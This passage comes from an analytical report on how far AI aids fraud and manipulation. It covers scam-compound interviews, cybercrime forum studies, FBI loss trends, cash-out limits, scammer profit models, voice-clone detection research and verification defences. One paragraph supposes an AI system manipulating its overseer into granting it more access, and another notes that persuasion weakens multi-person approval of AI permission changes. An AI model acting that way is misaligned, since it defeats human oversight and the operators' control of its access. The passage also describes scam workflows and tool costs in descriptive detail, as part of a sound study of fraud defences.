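Automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described practices such as using a model to write many versions of an opening "wrong number" text, or letting one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper.

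Gressel and colleagues nevertheless regard full automation as inevitable, because costs are falling and police raids make large workforces a liability. They also say they saw more automation of opening messages and early trust-building during the last year of interviews, but they give no figures. Their evidence for routine AI assistance is much stronger than their evidence for automation.

The result of 34 out of 34 shows that the FBI's count probably misses a lot of AI use. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If all those groups used AI as the interviewees described, AI was involved in up to 35% of all losses reported to the bureau, about eight times the share in its count. But the result does not mean that every scam operation uses AI. The researchers found interviewees through charities,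 survivor networks and personal contacts, and several may have worked in the same compounds under the same rules. Smaller operations elsewhere could work differently.

Even if all fraudsters used AI, that wouldn't prove it helps them much, because criminals, like other people, adopt cheap tools that help a little. The workers mostly used ordinary consumer accounts, which would be worth the price even if they saved each worker only a few minutes a day. An AI specialist at one syndicate told Gressel and colleagues that language models save time and make "our scripts more convincing", but he had a reason to value his own work, and nobody compared the syndicate's takings before and after it adopted the models.

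### What criminals discuss on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a different group of criminals, those who use underground cybercrime forums. In a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from more than 15 years, they found that AI had caused little disruption so far. Its main effects were in areas that criminals had already largely automated, such as social media bots and schemes to manipulate search results. AI also affected how criminals wrote approach emails and ran some romance scams.

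AI helped beginners less than many warnings predict. They got little use from AI coding tools because they could already download finished scripts, and most of the people who benefited were already skilled. As in the scam compounds, most criminals used mainstream products rather than models built for crime. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that these products' safeguards limit some harms.

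The study is a better guide to amateurs and small businesses than to organised crime, which the researchers excluded. Much of it also concerns programming, where people can use old scripts instead of AI. A scammer answering a particular victim's question about her divorce has no ready-made script that works as well as AI.

To study fraud, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments for *All the Pieces Matter!* from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. The posts and comments dated from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, three of preparation (technical tools, stolen data and methods) and three of operation (forged identities, attacks on banks and laundering). They found that generative AI had spread widely in the preparation communities but little in the operational ones.

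This pattern shows where criminals talk about AI, which may differ from where they use it. People go to a methods forum to discuss new tools, but someone in the middle of a fraud has little reason to describe it publicly. The operational communities also account for only about 10% of the posts. And the stage that Sundriyal and colleagues call execution centres on a community about banks, so it would capture little of the daily conversation with victims in which scam workers use ChatGPT. So the two sets of findings are compatible.

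### Did AI cause the rise in losses?

Officials and security companies often attribute the recent rise in fraud to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recorded about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, 25% more than the year before. Mike Centrella, a former senior US Secret Service official who now works for the cybersecurity company SecurityScorecard, told Straight Arrow that the rise was almost certainly due to AI. Straight Arrow also quoted employees of DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection, and ArmorPoint, which sells cybersecurity. These people see many attacks, but their employers gain when customers worry about AI, and none of them offers a measurement that separates the effect of AI from the effects of other causes.

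The article's examples show how hard that would be. A Californian woman lost $1,200 to a company that claimed it could arrange a meeting with the rapper Eminem, but Straight Arrow notes that it isn't clear whether the fraudsters used AI. In a survey, about 70% of small and midsized businesses had lost money to fraud in the past year, up from 35% or 40% in earlier years. An executive at Columbia Bank partly blamed AI for this, but the article mentions no comparison between businesses that criminals targeted with AI and those they targeted without it.

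Losses were also growing quickly before criminals had these tools. Losses reported to the FBI rose from about $1 billion in 2015 to $4.2 billion in 2020, or roughly 30% a year on average. They then jumped to $10.3 billion in 2022, although OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year, no faster than before, though the increase in dollars was larger because the starting total was higher.

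Changes in reporting make the trend even harder to interpret. Complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 the year before (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*), while the average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%. More complaints can mean more victims, but N.C. Cooperative Extension's *FBI Marks 25 Years of Cybercrime* (2026) attributes part of the long-term growth to a better-informed public. Some categories have changed too abruptly for AI to be a likely explanation. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose about 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Changes in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, probably account for some of that increase.

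The FBI's AI count can't show how much AI contributed to the rise in fraud losses, because there is no 2024 figure to compare it with. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million in AI-related losses that year, and there were no such losses the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise. AI's contribution could be larger if the count misses most AI use.

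Comparing individual losses doesn't help much either. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699, largely because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. In romance fraud and fake technical support, AI-related complaints had lower average losses than the rest. People who have lost more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

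### Four kinds of uplift

Whether AI has given fraudsters "modest" or "significant" uplift depends on the measure used. The cut-offs below are somewhat arbitrary, but without them the same evidence could support either word.

| Measure | Modest uplift | Significant uplift | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Up to twice as many victims per 100 people approached | More than twice as many | Probably modest, but unmeasured in real fraud |
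| Attempts per worker | Each worker handles up to twice as many targets | Each worker handles more than twice as many | Modest for long conversations, possibly significant for first contact |
| Range of languages | Better writing in languages that workers already know | Fraud in languages that workers don't know | Significant |
| Total losses | AI causes less than a quarter of losses | AI causes a quarter or more | Not established |

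The FBI's figures cannot give a success rate because the FBI learns about people who lost money, not the much larger number who ignored the scammer. The best evidence on success per attempt still comes from experiments. In the Braunschweig experiment, AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8 compared with generic emails, but the number of people who lose money may rise by less.

Whether AI lets each worker attempt more scams depends on how it compares with the scripts workers had before. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers received written dialogues and only had to copy and paste them. Copying replies from an AI instead saves little time, although those replies fit the victim better. Pilots in which one worker answers several victims at once could increase output much more, but the interviews provide no figures. First contact is easier to scale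 up because an opening message needs no knowledge of the recipient. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention at AARP, an organisation for older Americans, told Straight Arrow that criminals now use bots instead of people for outreach. Hughes and colleagues also found a real effect on first contact, but this part of the business was already highly automated.

The evidence for significant uplift is strongest for languages. The insiders described working in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and Gressel and colleagues say that AI gave operators native-level proficiency. Nobody tested how natural the messages sounded to native speakers, and criminals could already use older translation software or recruit people who spoke the language. Still, a worker who can hold a personal conversation for weeks in a language he doesn't know has gained a new ability. Losses might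 therefore grow faster in countries whose languages few scam workers speak, but the FBI's figures come mainly from Americans, so they are unlikely to show this clearly. The benefit should also carry over to political influence campaigns, which need the same fluency in their audience's language.

AI could have caused a substantial share of recent fraud losses even though the trend in total losses shows no visible break. If AI caused a quarter of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 and almost none in 2022, losses without AI would have grown by about 15% a year instead of 27%. That is slow compared with the previous decade, but possible if the surge of 2021 and 2022 was already fading.

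## Which limits on fraud lie outside persuasion, and do other kinds of manipulation share them?

How much a fraudster gains from better persuasion depends on the rest of his operation. A fraud has five steps:

1. **Reach:** the criminal gets a message to a possible victim.
2. **Reply:** the victim answers.
3. **Trust:** the victim comes to believe the criminal's story.
4. **Payment:** the victim sends money.
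5. **Cash-out:** the criminal turns the payment into money he can keep and use.

In the romance-baiting operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers send "wrong number" texts or write from dating profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100. In the first few conversations, they find out the target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and their team decides whether to continue. After weeks of friendly messages, the workers hand the victim to senior staff, who introduce a fake investment platform. One worker had heard that a ready-made copy of such a platform costs a little over $200.

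Senior staff often let victims withdraw some early "profits" to convince them the platform is real. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, traced more than 32,000 small trust-building payments a year from scammers to cryptocurrency exchanges popular with American and European investors. After these payments, senior staff press victims for larger sums, invent fees when they try to withdraw money, and launder the proceeds.

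A language model helps mostly with the first three steps. Payment and cash-out also depend on banks, exchanges and the people who move the money.

### Proceeds as the smaller of two amounts

A simple model of a gang's monthly income needs only two quantities. *A* is the money that victims agree to send, and *K* is the most that the gang can cash out. The gang's proceeds are the smaller of the two:

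proceeds = min(*A*, *K*)

Suppose two gangs each make £200,000 a month, and AI then doubles the amount their victims agree to send.

| | Victims agree to send | Cash-out capacity | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gang, before AI | £200,000 | £1,000,000 | £200,000 |
| First gang, with AI | £400,000 | £1,000,000 | £400,000 |
| Second gang, before AI | £1,000,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Second gang, with AI | £2,000,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

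The first gang doubles its income and the second gains nothing. A detective who knew only what each gang earned before AI could not tell which would benefit. For a gang between these extremes, suppose AI doubles the amount victims agree to send from £150,000 to £300,000. If the gang can cash out only £200,000, its income rises by a third.

Only a fixed limit on how much a gang can handle can completely cancel the benefit of better persuasion. If a bank blocks half of all fraudulent payments, it halves the gang's income, but convincing twice as many victims still doubles that income.

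### How tight is the limit on cash-out?

The best-known argument that cash-out is the bottleneck concerns stolen bank passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that American banks refund customers for transfers they did not authorise. Banks can afford these refunds only if they can usually reverse such transfers. In five thefts from small organisations that the paper cites, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million that criminals tried to take.

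A password thief therefore needs a *money mule*, someone who receives the stolen money and forwards it in a way that nobody can undo. Suppose the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, who is left $8,100 in debt and so bears the whole loss.

Mules were scarce. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that criminals might have as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every mule available. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, and most mules handle only one transfer. Prices in underground markets also suggested a shortage. Sellers asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password, which makes little sense if they could easily empty the account themselves.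 Florêncio and Herley point out that these were only asking prices, and some sellers were probably lying about what they had. Still, better phishing emails would mostly have given such thieves more passwords they couldn't use.

That conclusion does not apply directly to romance baiting, where persuasion solves part of the cash-out problem because the victim authorises the payment. A woman who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake platform does the job of a money mule, since she makes a transfer that her bank cannot easily reverse.

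Moving the money also seems easier in cryptocurrency. According to Griffin and Mei, criminal networks moved about $27.8 billion a year into suspicious exchange accounts from 2021 to 2023 and paid about 0.33% in transaction fees, compared with the 10% that the mule in the example kept. If moving the money were the main bottleneck, those who could do it would probably charge more. But transaction fees may be only part of what criminals pay to launder money, and the total may include money from other crimes. Griffin told American Banker that an earlier estimate of $75 billion over four years might include such money.

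Laundering capacity has also grown. Union of Arab Banks' *Chinese-Language Money Laundering Networks Processed $16.1B in Illicit Crypto* (2026) cites estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that laundering rose from roughly $10 billion in 2020 to more than $82 billion in 2025. The Record reports that Chainalysis found launderers moved to other platforms after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Huione Group, a Cambodian company whose marketplace hosted many of them, and Cambodia revoked the company's licence. So *K* is not fixed, at least over several years, although a gang that loses its launderer this week may still have to turn money away.

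AI could increase *K* too. Criminals recruit many mules with offers of fake jobs, such as "clearing agent" for a foreign firm, so a tool that helps them deceive victims could also help them recruit more mules. Criminals can also use AI to open accounts under false names. Florêncio and Herley thought this difficult because American banks required identity documents and a visit to a branch. Intel 471's *How you can defend against AI-driven fraud and phishing* (2025) reports that criminals now sell face-swapping and fake documents to get past identity checks. The company sells intelligence about such threats, and its report gives no figure for how many accounts criminals have opened this way.

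The need to cash out is therefore a strong limit on theft from bank accounts but probably a weak one on cryptocurrency investment fraud. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's count, so better persuasion could well earn criminals more money from the type of fraud where they already seem to use AI most.

### How much labour AI could replace

Building trust takes far more labour than the other steps. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts and floor plans sketched by trafficking victims to reconstruct the staffing of a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust. The other 13% took the fraud victims' money, managed the division, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology.

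If AI did all the work of the 87%, about 39 people could produce what 300 had produced. Output per remaining worker would be about 7.7 times as high (1/0.13). The gain would be much smaller if AI did only part of that work.

| Share of first contact and trust-building done by AI | Staff needed for the same output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0 times |
| Half | 170 | 1.8 times |
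| 90% | 65 | 4.6 times |
| All | 39 | 7.7 times |

The factor of 7.7 is a ceiling only under several assumptions:

- the number of staff at each step reflects how much work the step takes;
- AI needs no supervision and hands over victims who are as likely to pay as before;
- the 13% are already fully occupied and do not get faster themselves;
- other divisions have a similar staff structure.

The second assumption favours AI, since someone would probably have to watch for mistakes. The third may be too strict, because some of the 13% presumably manage the 87%. A division without those workers would need fewer managers, so the gain could exceed 7.7 times.

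Higher output per worker does not necessarily increase fraud. If the 39 remaining people are already busy, the division defrauds as many victims as before with fewer staff. To defraud 7.7 times as many, it would have to retrain the other 261 people for the senior jobs, find enough new victims and launder the extra money. Retraining might be slow, because insiders said syndicates give the final stage only to their most skilled people, since a mistake there can waste weeks of work. It would be unnecessary if AI agents could also take over the senior jobs.

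Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than AI, so syndicates have so far had little reason to replace their workers. Managers threaten workers who miss quotas and keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for amenities. One worker said he was billed even for "breathing seaside air". Replacing workers held under these conditions saves very little in wages.

Intel 471 found a similar barrier in phishing. In its analysis, which runs to July 2025, criminals used AI mainly to draft and translate text. The cost and complexity of connecting models to their other systems hindered full automation, and existing services already ran phishing campaigns cheaply. One of them, LabHost, managed entire campaigns for about $200 a month before police shut it down.

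Both findings depend on prices in 2024 and 2025 and on who is paying. A political campaign that pays canvassers by the hour, or a lone fraudster with no staff, would save more by using AI than a syndicate that uses forced labour. The low cost of forced labour has slowed automation in scam compounds, but that is no reason to expect the same delay elsewhere.

### Why scammers look for gullible people

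Labour costs also affect whom fraudsters target. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Since many people associate Nigeria with scams, he asked why a scammer who lies about everything else would not claim to be in Switzerland.

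Herley argues that sending emails costs almost nothing but answering replies takes work. Someone who corresponds for two weeks and then becomes suspicious has wasted the scammer's time and paid nothing. An absurd story puts such people off before they reply, and the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

His formula for the scammer's expected profit is:

profit = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

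The scammer could pursue *N* people, and a share *d* of them would pay if pursued. He pursues a share *t* of those who would pay and gains *G* from each, after costs. He also pursues a share *f* of those who would not pay and loses *C* on each.

If he pursues everyone, *t* and *f* both equal 1, and he makes a profit only when:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and an unsuccessful conversation costs $20 in labour. The scammer then breaks even if about one person in 101 pays. If AI cuts the cost of the conversation to 20 cents, he breaks even at one in 10,001. (The small saving on people who do pay makes almost no difference.)

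This change could make a different email more profitable. Suppose a scammer can send either an absurd story or a plausible one to a million addresses. The absurd story gets 100 replies, and 20 of those people pay. The plausible story gets 5,000 replies, and 40 pay.

| Email | Share of repliers who pay | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd story | 20% | $38,400 | $39,984 |
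| Plausible story | 0.8% | −$19,200 | $79,008 |

When cheap AI replaces human labour, the scammer should switch from the absurd story to the plausible one, and he then defrauds twice as many people. The AI in this example is no more persuasive than the human it replaces. The share of conversations that end in payment falls from 20% to 0.8%, so someone who measured only success per conversation would think the scammer had got worse.

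The figures in the example are invented, and Herley's explanation is an inference. He had no scammers' accounts and did not test whether a more believable email earns less. Scammers might mention Nigeria because they copy one another's templates. But the scam compounds provide direct evidence that fraudsters filter their targets to save labour. Workers there drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

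Cheap conversation would probably move this filtering to a later step rather than end it, because senior staff still handle the final stage. Suppose a tenth of the people who reply to the plausible email but never pay reach a senior worker, and each takes up $200 of that worker's time. These 496 people would cost the scammer $99,200, and he would again lose about $20,000. He would need a way to screen them before the handover.

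Cheap AI would also weaken scam-baiting, a defence Herley recommends in which volunteers pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. Herley calculated that adding false targets can reduce fraud far more than proportionately, because each real victim becomes harder to find profitably. When each wasted conversation costs a scammer 20 cents, volunteers have to waste a hundred times as many to do the same damage.

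### What has to happen after persuasion succeeds

A person who wants something other than money may need fewer steps. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley observes that attackers without a financial motive are often finished once they get access to what they wanted. For example, attackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices, all without needing a mule or a launderer. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone for his bank account, but Herley replied that they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from the attack.

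Florêncio and Herley used this difference to argue that it was good news when hackers turned from causing trouble for fun to making money, because banks have centuries of experience with fraud and most other targets have none.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of manipulation. The table lists what the persuader still needs once someone believes him. Except for the row on fraud, the entries are based on how elections and organisations work, not on measurements.

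| Aim | What must still happen | What can still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The victim pays, and the criminal cashes out | A bank blocks or reverses the payment, or the criminal has no way to launder it |
| Political influence | The voter keeps paying attention, holds the new belief until polling day and votes, and enough others do the same | The other side answers, the effect fades, or the margin is too wide |
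| A harmful high-stakes decision | The person has the authority to decide, and perhaps a second person signs | A colleague refuses, or a procedure delays the decision |
| Harm to a person's own beliefs | Possibly nothing | The person changes her mind, perhaps with help from others |

**Political influence** has no cash-out step, but it shares fraud's labour costs. A campaign with $100,000 can pay for 5,000 conversations at $20 each or 500,000 at 20 cents. If one conversation in 50 persuades a voter to switch from the leading candidate, the campaign gains 100 switches at the higher price and 10,000 at the lower. To overturn a lead of 16,000 votes it needs 8,001, because each switch cuts the lead by two. The cheaper conversations would therefore win the election, but if a quarter of the persuaded voters change their minds again before polling day, only 7,500 switches remain and the campaign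 loses.

A modest improvement in persuasion could therefore change the result of an election or leave it the same. The campaign also has to find 500,000 of its opponent's supporters who are willing to talk to it. Once conversations cost little, voters' attention could become the main limit, as cash-out is for some fraudsters. The campaign might run out of willing people before it ran out of money.

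Herley's profit condition limits political actors less than it limits criminals. A gang that loses money on every target has to stop, but a government that wants to influence a foreign election can accept the loss as long as its budget covers it.

Some high-stakes decisions require more people to agree than others. A patient can stop taking her medicine without anyone's approval, but a company may require two directors to sign a large contract, and an AI developer may require several engineers to approve a change to a system's permissions. These requirements can provide some of the protection that banks provide against fraud, but they are more vulnerable to persuasion because the manipulator can try to convince each person whose approval is needed.

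Suppose a manipulator has a 20% chance of convincing each of two signatories, who judge the proposal separately. The chance of convincing both is 4%. If better AI doubles each chance to 40%, the chance of convincing both quadruples to 16%. The second signature still helps, but its benefit shrinks quickly as persuasion improves. If the second person normally signs whatever the first has approved, the second signature may not help much even before the AI improves.

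An AI system that manipulates its overseer into granting it more access would not need to turn that access into money, because the access itself might be the goal. Its operators could protect themselves as banks do, by making such permissions easy to reverse. That would prevent only the harm that the system had not yet done when they noticed the manipulation. Even if they withdrew a password within seconds, they might not be able to recover data that the system had already sent elsewhere.

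**Harm to a person's own beliefs** takes the fewest steps. If a chatbot convinces a man that his wife is plotting against him, the harm begins as soon as he believes it. The manipulator still has to reach him and hold his attention, but the damage to his marriage does not depend on a bank, an election or a second signatory. Fraud losses are therefore a poor guide to how much of this harm better persuasion could cause. The model of proceeds would have no *K* here, and each additional person convinced would be harmed.

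## Do people's checking habits protect them, and against what?

When a caller claims to be from her bank, a customer can check him in two ways. She can judge from his voice and story whether he is genuine (*detection*), or she can hang up and ring the number on her card (*verification*). Verification means checking a request through an independent channel or procedure, whatever the message looks like. People are bad at detecting AI voices, and warning them mostly makes them distrust real voices too. Verification depends much less on the quality of the fake, but it works only for claims that an independent source can confirm.

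### What listeners can tell from a voice

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested about 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 people in more depth. Each survey participant heard one recorded call or read its transcript. The scam calls followed five scripts: a problem with a MasterCard, a problem with a Gmail account, an appeal for a donation, a story about the police and a grandmother, and a plea from a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems and from people, for comparison.

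*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that participants who heard an AI voice identified it as AI 70.3% of the time. But participants who heard a real person correctly called the voice human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. This group took about two-thirds of the human voices for AI, so the 70.3% figure overstates how well participants could tell the two apart.

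A standard measure called *d′* ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to give one answer:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI voices that listeners call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human voices that they call AI. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In this study, *d′* is 0.53 (*z* of the hit rate) − 0.43 (*z* of the false-alarm rate), or about 0.1. A listener with a *d′* of 0 is guessing, and one with a *d′* of 0.1 and no leaning towards either answer would be right 52% of the time.

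If she receives 200 calls, half of them from AI voices, then at the study's rates she labels 70 of the AI voices and 67 of the human ones as AI. Only 70 of those 137 labels are right, or 51%. If one call in ten came from an AI voice, her "AI" labels would be right about 10.5% of the time, so they would give her almost no new information.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found that players of an online game showed more ability to tell real speech from fake. The 1,768 players listened to short clips, about half of them fake, and said whether each was real. Müller and Choong compared the results with those from a similar 2021 game.

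| Test | Fake voices called fake | Real voices called fake | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Listening game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Scam calls, 2026 | 70.3% | about 67% | 0.1 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing signs of synthesis, only more sceptical of real speech. The drop in *d′* suggests that they became worse at it too. If the 2026 players had been no more inclined to answer "fake" than the 2021 players, they would have caught about 68% of the fakes. They still caught more than 71%, partly because they called more recordings fake, whether real or not. However, the later game used different recordings, including real speech from collections published after 2021, and some of those may have been harder to judge.

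Players of the game could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned the right answer after each round. People on a phone call can do neither. The scam scripts probably also confused listeners, since participants in the voice-call study rated the AI callers as less human when they read a scam script than when they read a neutral one. Some people may have noticed that the request was suspicious and concluded that the caller was a machine. If so, they may be quite good at identifying scams despite being bad at identifying AI.

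*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller test that also used scam scripts, asked 22 people to classify 16 clips. It reports a *d′* of about zero and 37.5% of answers correct. These results don't fit together, because someone who couldn't tell AI voices from human ones would get about 50% right when half the clips are AI. Accuracy that low would mean that listeners were systematically misled, which could happen in a test with only two AI voices and two human ones. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, although the researchers had written the same "uhs" and "ums" into both versions of each script. Many listeners were confident in their wrong answers.

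Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes two experiments with 300 Scottish participants. Those who learned that AI can reproduce Scottish accents and dialects became less likely to call voices human, but no better at distinguishing human voices from AI ones. A general warning about AI scams had little effect by itself. The university presents the message about accents as protection against fraud. It could help if doubt leads people to ring back, but people who just hang up will also hang up on genuine calls from their bank.

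### What made people comply

The 36% compliance rate in the voice-call study warrants the same caution as the 70.3%, because it includes participants who said they *might* do what the cloned "sister" asked as well as those who said they would. According to the news article *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work*, only 6.5% said yes, while 29.6% were unsure. A scammer can keep talking to unsure people, so they are still valuable targets, but they have not agreed to pay. The 16.5% average across all five scams also combines the two answers.

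Participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller sounded. Each extra point for persuasiveness, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of a "yes" or "unsure" by 2.58, which would raise a 10% chance of giving one of those answers to about 22%. Sounding human made no difference once the researchers took the other ratings into account. One interviewee compared a caller to software repeating what its programmer had given it, but kept engaging with the call.

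This finding is weaker than it looks, because the same people rated the caller and said what they would do. Someone inclined to help will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so the rating may partly measure compliance itself. The ratings also rose and fell together. A human-sounding voice might make a caller more persuasive, and an analysis that holds persuasiveness constant would hide that effect. Still, recognising an AI voice did not make everyone refuse. The scripts also made a large difference. A human voice asking for a donation got a "yes" or "unsure" 32.6% of the time, nearly as often as the cloned voice of a sister.

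All these figures come from people who listened to recordings of someone else's call. The "sister" was a clone of a researcher none of them knew, and the team had edited out the AI systems' refusals and disclaimers. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a more realistic test with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice from the other's number. The participants found the calls highly persuasive, but 14 people are too few to give a useful compliance rate.

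Heiding and colleagues consider cheap automation a bigger danger than unusual persuasive skill. They estimate that a human caller on the average US wage of $34.55 an hour would lose a scammer $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make $1 to $3 an hour. Before wages, the human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour, so one who cost less than about $4.50 an hour would be more profitable than any AI system in the study. This fits the finding that scam compounds still use forced labour. But one person can make only one call at a time.

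### Why people seldom check

Unlike participants in a listening test, most people who receive a fraudulent call have not been asked to judge whether the voice is real. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his *truth-default theory* (2014) that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. This habit serves people well because most of what they hear is honest, but it leaves them exposed to a liar who avoids these triggers. Levine also argues that people usually discover lies later, through evidence or a confession, rather than from the liar's behaviour.

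Two recent cases fit this account. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, wired $5,400 to a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played a recording of the daughter's panicked voice. She realised it was a scam only when her daughter did not appear at the agreed place. She then rang her daughter, who was at work. In the German town of Kühlungsborn, an 80-year-old woman set off with money for her granddaughter's "bail" after a call from someone who sounded like her daughter. On the way she happened to meet her grandson, who called the police. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* says nobody knows whether that caller used AI.

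Other psychologists doubt that belief is automatic. Chris Street argues that people who lack good clues make a reasonable guess from the situation. They usually guess "true" because most statements are true, but guess "false" when they expect lies. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and others argue that people constantly weigh how plausible a claim is and how reliable its source is, a habit they call *epistemic vigilance*.

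Listeners in the voice-call study suspected two-thirds of the real people, so they were mostly not believing by default, which seems to favour Street. But the researchers had asked them to judge the caller, and Levine's theory is about what people do when nobody asks them to. In the week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants who had no reason to expect an AI mostly didn't suspect one.

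This disagreement affects which defences should work. If Street is right, teaching people to expect AI voices could make them check more often. If Levine is right, many people will never become suspicious, so they need a procedure to follow even when they have no doubts. In either case, suspicion may not be enough, since Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expressed suspicion during scam calls and complied anyway.

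### How well training works

Many employers try to create the habit of checking by sending staff fake phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such campaigns among 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

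Some of that gap exists because certain people are always more likely to click, out of habit or because their job involves a lot of email. After trying to remove such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the advice raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, or about an eighth to two-thirds of the gap. They suggest that a harmless mistake may embolden people. The study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a page. But pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase.

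A randomised trial avoids this problem by leaving some staff untrained. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran one for eight months with about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Trained staff fell for the simulated emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result from 20 companies with more than 1,300 employees. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within six months of regular tests and mandatory training, then stayed level. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But the fall could have other causes, such as easier emails or staff learning to recognise the company's tests. Most people who fail once also pass the next time without help from training. Even in the university data, where training seemed useless or harmful, 80% of those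 who clicked on one email did not click on the next.

Training may still be worthwhile if it gets people to report attacks, since one report can protect everyone else. The university's staff reported only 5.6% of the emails.

### What procedures add

Calling back works because a scammer who can imitate a daughter's voice and display her number usually can't answer her phone. German police therefore tell people to hang up and call a number they already know, and Notebookcheck adds that they should use the number in their own address book rather than press redial. The police also suggest agreeing on a code word or asking a question that only the real relative could answer. Callers tend to respond to such questions by crying or passing the phone to a "lawyer", so it is safer to hang up first.

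None of this advice comes with an estimate of how many frauds it prevents, and it helps only if people follow it. Suppose a scam convinces 65 of every 1,000 people, and 80% of those ring their relative before paying, so 13 lose money. If a better AI convinces 130 and the same share check, 26 lose money. The number could more than double if the more convincing caller also talks more people out of checking. Customers can't skip the check if their bank refuses to release any large transfer without a call-back.

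Phishing-resistant login takes the decision away from the user. A *passkey* or a physical security key proves the user's identity with a cryptographic signature that is valid only for the real website's address. If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of her company's login page, the key produces nothing the attacker can use on the real site, even if she is sure the page is genuine. Text-message codes give less protection because a victim can read one out to a caller, which she can't do with a key's signature. In 2019 Google reported that text-message codes had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones in its research, while security keys had stopped all attacks of both kinds.

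Attackers can still get around a strong login by persuading a help desk to reset the password. In *Scam (increasingly) likely*, Stephanie Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM's clients, says her team calls help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a reset, and that this has worked every time. IBM sells security services and she gives no numbers, but the weakness she describes is real.

Requiring a second person to approve a payment has a similar weakness when both people rely on the same evidence. In the Hong Kong case of the fake finance chief, a second employee watching the same video call might also have approved the payment. If that employee had phoned the finance chief's office instead, they would have had a good chance of stopping it.

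### Where verification stops working

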